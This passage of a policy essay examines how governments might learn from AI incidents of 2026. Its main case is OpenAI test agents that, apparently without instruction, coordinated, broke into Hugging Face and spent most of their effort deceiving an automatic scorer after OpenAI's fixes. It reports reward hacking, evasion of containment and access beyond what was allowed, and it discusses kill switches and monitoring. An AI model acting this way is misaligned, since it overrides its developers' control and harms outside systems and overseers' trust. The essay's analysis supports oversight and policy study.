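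Australia has a more direct reason to act because the agents reached one of its public services. Its government could improve the portal's security, but that would protect only one system. The larger problem is that a foreign company's test can affect Australians while their government has little say over how the company runs it. To address this, Australia would need either a right to prompt notification from foreign developers or an agreement with Washington.

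### Jervis's conditions in 2026

For heads of government, the intrusion met few of Jervis's four conditions for an event to strongly affect a person. They heard about it from officials or the news, late in their careers, and it did not harm most of their citizens.

The OpenAI and Hugging Face employees who investigated the attack meet more of the conditions for a formative experience, as do the American officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship. An analyst who was 30 in 2026 could be running an intelligence agency in the 2040s and might still distrust any report written with AI, even if AI has become much more reliable. Garton Ash mentions an open letter in which more than a thousand people at leading AI companies called for a deliberate slowdown. The letter fits the idea that closeness to an event matters, but many of the signers may have been worried about AI for years.

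People also learn more from an event when they know of few others like it, so how much a leader learns from this attack depends on how he or she classifies it. A leader who sees it as an attack by AI agents acting on their own will find almost no precedent and should learn a great deal. One who sees it as a computer break-in can compare it with thousands of others that caused more damage, and one who sees it as an episode in a contest with China will think of the Cold War. Only the leader who focuses on the AI agents has much reason to ask whether companies can control their models.

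Hegemon suggests a less familiar comparison, between controlling AI and keeping an army under civilian control. A government has to give its army enough power to defend the country, but the army could use that power against the government. No reform removes this risk for good, so civilians have to keep supervising. The comparison draws attention to control, which the analogy of a race with China leaves out, but it is less useful for finding remedies. Officers can fear prison or hope for promotion, but it is unclear whether an AI agent responds to threats similarly.

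### Why leaders may learn too little

OpenAI itself learned too little from early warnings before the attack. By its own account, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team blocked the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. The people in charge of that response did not know about the messages or what they meant. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or did not act on.

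Governments may learn too little from the incidents for other reasons too. The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that the incidents are ambiguous, remote from most people's lives and too minor to create lasting political pressure. Competition also discourages governments from acting on them, because a government that slows its own companies may help a rival's. Both of the main episodes also look like successes, as near misses often do, because Hugging Face contained the attack and officers stopped the boarding.

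The lack of harm is a poor reason to ignore the July attack, because a harmless event can still be strong evidence. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the leading companies cannot reliably contain their agents. If they cannot, she would expect an escape of this kind in half of all years. If they can, she would expect one in only 2 per cent of years. After one escape, her estimate should be

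(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

The figures are invented, but the calculation does not include the size of the damage. The size matters much more for how much effort the problem deserves than for whether the problem exists.

### Why they may learn too much, or the wrong thing

The same attack is weak evidence for some of the claims people have linked to it. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, he wrote that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a former colleague, agreed and put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10 per cent. They may have good arguments, but an intrusion during a hacking test could easily happen even if AI never threatens human survival. Hegemon also points out that there are no past cases from which to calculate such a percentage, so it can only express how confident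 someone feels.

Biddle argues that the fear of rogue AI drew attention away from the Chinese ship episode, in which a model under direct human supervision nearly misled the United States into a confrontation. He is partly right, since bills about kill switches and pauses would do little about an analyst who trusts a chatbot. But he overstates the danger when he writes that the episode could have led to human extinction. That would have required the boarding, a Chinese military response and escalation to a nuclear war severe enough to kill everyone.

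A rule designed around the July attack could also miss the next one. A kill switch, for instance, works only if somebody knows that an agent needs to be shut off. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. Earlier detection would have helped more than a faster way to shut the agents down.

Leaders may also wrongly blame the July attack on poor security alone, since that is the simplest explanation, and conclude that the remedy is better barriers around the tests. The news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers had not intended. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents. The events of early July support them, because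 OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and the agents found others within days.

People can also blame AI for something humans did. After an American missile strike killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school, critics suspected that AI had chosen the target. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human error instead. Some of these sources may have had reason to protect a technology the Pentagon wants to use more. If they are right, leaders can learn very little about AI from the deadliest event that people attributed to it in 2026.

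### The Hugging Face case on Neustadt and May's lists

In September 2026, a minister who wanted to analyze the July attack using Neustadt and May's procedure would first need to know who had written the accounts she was reading.

Hugging Face, the victim, published a technical account in late July, but it could describe only what the attackers did on its own systems, not what had happened inside OpenAI. OpenAI, which had the fullest records and the strongest interest in how the incident was portrayed, published a 37-page report on 26 August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the instructions it had given the agents.

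The third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is the most independent. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, though Greenblatt came from another research group, Redwood Research. They read about 1,300 records of the agents' work, including the text the models produce while reasoning through a task. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they disclose. But OpenAI supplied the records and limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warning signs of May and June.

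From these accounts the minister's lists might look like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human instruction to do so. | What instructions did the agents have? | The agents were looking for the answers to the test. |
| OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour in May. | How much did training contribute, and how much the conditions of the test? | Only an experimental model would do this. |
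| Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. | How many similar events has nobody noticed? | Better barriers and monitoring will prevent another attack. |

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. Most of their effort went into deceiving the automatic scorer, and their written reasoning was mainly about how it worked and how to fool it. This contradicted the first presumption, reported by Fortune (2026) in July, that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's data for answers. OpenAI added that the scorer it actually used did not run the check the agents were trying to evade, so the attack gained them nothing. Several weeks after these findings appeared, Common Dreams still reported that the agents had broken in to steal the answers.

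The agents kept going after they had the answers, so hiding the answers better would not be enough. OpenAI also needs to look at what its training rewards and at what agents do when a task seems impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The second presumption is also doubtful. An experimental model led the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released to the public, also took part. OpenAI says the public version has safeguards that were absent from the test. Those may be enough, but this response doesn't address the model itself.

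The minister might choose as a precedent the worm that Robert Morris, a graduate student, released on the early internet in November 1988. It spread much further than he had intended and disrupted several thousand computers. Both the worm and the agents exploited weaknesses in other people's systems, neither was meant to cause damage, and experts had to reconstruct afterwards what each had done. But the worm could only follow the program Morris had written, while the agents devised new methods. Users also noticed the worm's disruption at once, and Morris, unlike the agents' developers, was not competing for customers. These differences suggest that the agents are harder to predict and their developers slower to report. Within weeks of the worm, the US government funded a centre to coordinate responses to such attacks. This response is still a useful precedent, because the centre did not depend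 on how the worm worked.

If the minister drew a timeline, it would start in May, when OpenAI first had signs of trouble. She would then have a reason to ask why one team's observations did not reach another, which she would not have if the timeline started on 11 July.

Last comes Alexander's question: what new fact would make her change the plan? If she intends to rely on voluntary measures, she might name these in advance:

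- agents break into an outside system again, at a company that has already adopted the new controls;
- a victim discovers an intrusion before the developer does, as Hugging Face did;
- an intrusion interrupts a public service.

If she favours strict regulation, she should name the evidence that would change her mind. For example, she might relax the rules if independent testers with full access to several companies' models found no such behaviour for two years. The answers are most useful if she writes them down before the next incident. Anthropic had reported its fourth cybersecurity incident by 9 September, and a minister who had not decided in advance what would change her mind could treat each new report as one more minor event.

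### Would it take a catastrophe?

Many observers expect governments to act together only after a much worse incident. Garton Ash reports that a paper from Chatham House, a British research institute, argues that only a major crisis will bring about global coordination on AI. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA he expects deadly mistakes with military AI to recur until a catastrophic one forces everyone to reconsider. These predictions fit Reiter's theory that people learn mainly from large events.

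Garton Ash thinks even the Chatham House view is too optimistic. He is over 90 per cent sure that some AI disaster will happen but doubts that one would be enough. Companies would still compete for profit and the United States and China for power, and the disaster would hurt some countries much more than others. A government that escaped the damage might see an opportunity to get ahead.

His doubt is reasonable, but governments can cooperate without a catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their navies after collisions that had not led to war, and the incident channel of September 2026 did not need a disaster either. Governments seem able to make narrow agreements about a danger they both recognise. Chatham House and Garton Ash may still be right about a broad agreement that limits what each country can build, since both sides would have to give up far more.

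Leaders could also draw the wrong lesson from a disaster, because they would be under pressure to act before anyone had established the cause. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, has predicted a very significant event affecting critical infrastructure by about February 2027. If she is right, the first explanation may well be mistaken, as it was after the July attack, and laws written in the first month could stay in force after that explanation has been corrected.

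### Signs to watch for by 2028

Heads of government will probably underlearn from the incidents of 2026 unless a more harmful one follows. They have little first-hand experience of the incidents, the visible damage was small, and the race with China gives them a reason to ignore it. Overlearning could happen in the same country, and is more likely among people who write detailed rules and company procedures. They need a concrete case to work from, and the Hugging Face attack is the best documented.

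By the end of 2028, these would be signs of underlearning:

- Governments still hear about escapes only when a company or its victim chooses to disclose them.
- No outside investigator has a right to run the models involved and examine their training data, as METR has asked.
- The United States and China have not used or even tested their incident channel, although reportable incidents have occurred.
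- Military analysts can still circulate a report written with AI before anyone has checked it against the original evidence.

Other signs would point to overlearning:

- Rules set out exactly how companies must isolate hacking tests but ignore agents in other kinds of work.
- Companies run fewer demanding tests because an escape during a test brings penalties, so they find fewer problems before release.
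- Officials treat every software fault as an escape, and the serious reports get lost among the minor ones.

Researchers would also need evidence of what leaders believed beforehand to trace any change in their views to the events of 2026. In June 2026, for example, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that troops had to be very careful about using AI in lethal operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026). That spring, his command had produced the false report about the Chinese ship. He may have been thinking of that report, but he may equally have held this view for years.

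Two years without a serious intrusion would also be little proof that leaders had solved the problem, since a quiet spell can happen even when the risk is high. To find out, they would have to look at independent testers' findings and at how many escapes companies had caught before they caused damage.
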